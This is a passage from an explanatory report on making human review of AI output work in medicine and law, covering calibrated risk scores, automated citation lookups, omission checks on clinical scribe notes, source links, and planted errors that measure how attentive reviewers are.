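The scores also have to be well calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the drafts with a score of 10% contain an error. If the scores ranked the drafts correctly but were ten times too low, the risky drafts would score 2.1%, below the 3.3% threshold, and nobody would review anything. An organisation can avoid this by always reviewing the highest-scoring fifth of drafts, but then it needs some other way to know that a fifth is the right amount.

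Routing might also raise the catch rate through the prevalence effect, because 21% of the drafts reviewers see in this example contain errors, instead of 5%. But items with low model confidence are often hard for people too, and reviewers may adopt the model's wrong answers.

Simple rules can do part of the routing without scores. Utah excludes controlled substances from all its prescribing pilots, and it removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from Doctronic's list. Such rules depend on the possible harm (*L*) and not on the chance of error (*p*), so they still work when a wrong output has a high confidence score.

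Routing in the refill pilot could also change over time. Doctronic's co-chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more medications after seeing which escalations were too cautious. That would save physicians' time, and 9 needless escalations in 100 is a lot. However, the earlier approvals would be evidence about the system before it was tuned, so the count of clean cases should probably restart for the requests that the AI would newly approve.

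Whatever the method, someone should review a random sample of the items that would otherwise skip review. Without that sample, the organisation learns about errors mainly in the items it already suspected, and it can't tell whether its scores are still calibrated.

### Checking citations against court records

Some checks are cheap enough to run on every output, so routing is unnecessary. For example, a program can look up every citation in a brief at almost no cost, which is worth doing even if errors are very rare.

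How much a lookup can catch depends on the type of error. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson sort citation errors into five types. They planted errors of each type in excerpts from legal briefs, most of them federal appeals briefs filed before lawyers commonly used AI, and asked AI models to find the errors. GPT-5 with access to legal databases and web search performed best.

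| Error | What a checker needs | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A database of citations | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case from the one named | A database of citations | 97.1% |
| The quotation does not match the opinion | The text of the opinion | 82.6% |
| The case does not support the point | The text of the opinion | 84.0% |
| The page number is wrong | The text with official page numbers | 18.2% |

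Overall, GPT-5 caught 82.8% of the errors with search, nearly 20 percentage points more than without it. It also found more than ten genuine mistakes that the briefs' human authors had missed, including a citation to volume 216 of a law report instead of volume 276.

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may do better on quotations and unsupported claims. A better model won't solve the problem with page numbers, because free databases often lack the official pagination. For quotations, an ordinary text search should be more reliable than GPT-5 was, if the program has the full text of the opinion.

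The Free Law Project, a US non-profit, offers developers a free service that compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million in its database, according to Hicks. The service flags those it can't find. The database is incomplete, so some of the flagged cases will be real, and a person has to look up each one elsewhere before accusing anyone of inventing it.

A lookup would have caught the invented cases in many of the filings that led to court sanctions, but it would not have fixed the corrected brief in *Leiske*, which misdescribed real cases. Other faults are even harder to catch and can occur in a brief whose citations are all correct. Hicks cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up or dropped good arguments from earlier filings.

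It is probably best to run the lookup before a lawyer reads the brief, so that the lawyer can spend their time checking whether the cases support the argument. However, a lawyer who sees a report with no warnings may skip the reading. Courts could also run the program when a brief arrives, as Liu and colleagues suggest. This would be too late to protect the lawyer from sanctions, but it would come before the judge relied on the brief. It would also help people who represent themselves and can't afford a commercial legal database.

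### Listing what a note should contain

An omission, unlike a citation, leaves nothing in the text for a program to check. This may be why AI judges of clinical notes do so badly on omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a test outside medicine in which models were given the original and edited documents side by side. The models were good at finding inserted text, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% when the edit was a deletion.

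Checking the statements an output contains already works fairly well. In a study that Fox and colleagues describe in their scribe audit, an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in summaries of hospital stays.

Listing the facts in the transcript first turns each possible omission into a check of this kind. Fox and colleagues built one version as a series of steps and the other as a single long prompt. The single prompt cost about a tenth as much to run when a consultation had one note. The advantage of the stepwise version was that each flag included the missing fact and how serious it was.

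Suppose 15.4% of drafts omit something important, as in the scribe audit. At the rates from the planted-error test, 1,000 drafts would produce the following flags.

| Version | Omissions caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 38 | 116 | 23 | 62% |
| Single prompt | 57 | 97 | 52 | 52% |

A clinician who was at the visit can deal with a flag such as "penicillin allergy not recorded" in seconds, so either version would probably be worth using at these rates. But the rates did not hold for notes from commercial scribes, so a hospital would have to reset the threshold using its own notes.

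It would also need transcripts, because clinicians' notes are an unreliable reference for checking accuracy. Fox and colleagues compared 98 human-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. By their strict standard, every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note.

Running the stepwise version before the clinician's review could raise the share of omissions caught from 33%, the rate for the clinician alone, to about 50%. This assumes that the stepwise version flags 24.6% of omissions and that the clinician fixes all of those and finds a third of the rest.

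This gain disappears if the clinician stops looking for anything the program hasn't flagged. It reaches zero when the catch rate for unflagged omissions falls from 33% to about 12%. That drop is large but not implausible, given how many unannounced events people with an alerting aid missed in Skitka's flight simulation.

### Highlights and source links

Highlighting doubtful passages carries the same risk. In an early field experiment at the consulting firm Accenture, business researchers used a tool that marked possible errors and omissions in AI-written text. The highlights made their work more accurate without significantly increasing the time it took, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*.

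The result is encouraging, but people may have caught fewer errors in the text without highlights even though overall accuracy rose. An experimenter could test this by planting errors in both highlighted and plain passages, then comparing the catch rate in the plain passages with the rate for the same passages in a version without highlights. The original experiment also dates from the first years of ChatGPT, when mistakes were more frequent and people had less experience reading its output.

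More recent evidence comes from reliability ratings, which are a kind of highlight for a whole answer. In the follow-up to Qazi's trial, a package that included these ratings improved physicians' scores, but its other parts may explain some of the improvement.

Links from each sentence to its source save the reviewer from searching for it. The law students who had quotations from the case file along with AI recommendations were faster and more accurate. Few remedies for weak review improve both speed and accuracy, and most take extra time.

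Links help less when the source only appears to support the sentence, as in the dermatology experiment. A busy reviewer may also treat the link itself as proof and never open it.

Links from the note to the transcript can't reveal an omission, because a missing sentence has no link. Links from the transcript to the note would be more useful. If the software greyed out every fact in the transcript that the note had recorded, a clinician could quickly see what the note left out. Much of a conversation doesn't belong in a note, however, so the display would need to highlight allergies, medicines and symptoms to be readable.

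### Planted errors in daily work

Airports test whether their baggage screeners are paying attention. Software occasionally adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and notifies the screener afterwards that it was a test. A hospital or newsroom could make similar tests a permanent part of its gate by occasionally planting errors in drafts and telling reviewers afterwards.

Planted errors take little of a doctor's time. If one draft in 50 contains a planted error, a doctor who signs 600 notes a month sees 12 of them. If it takes 30 seconds to fix each error and read the feedback, that adds up to six minutes a month.

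Twelve planted errors a month are too few to judge an individual doctor. A doctor who catches six of them could have a true catch rate from about 25% to 75%. But 31 doctors, the number in the UC Davis pilot, would together see 372 planted errors a month, enough to measure the group's catch rate to within about five percentage points. A hospital could then notice if the rate fell after a software update or was lower at the end of the day.

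If planting errors raises the catch rate, the hospital should keep planting them, because the measured rate would apply only while the tests continue. The planted errors should also be the kinds its scribe really makes, since doctors who learn to spot an absurd dose will pass the test but may still miss an omitted symptom.

A planted error in a clinical draft is more dangerous than a fictional weapon in an X-ray image, because colleagues sometimes act on drafts before anyone signs them. The software should therefore show the error only to the doctor reviewing the note and keep it out of every other copy, including the signed one.
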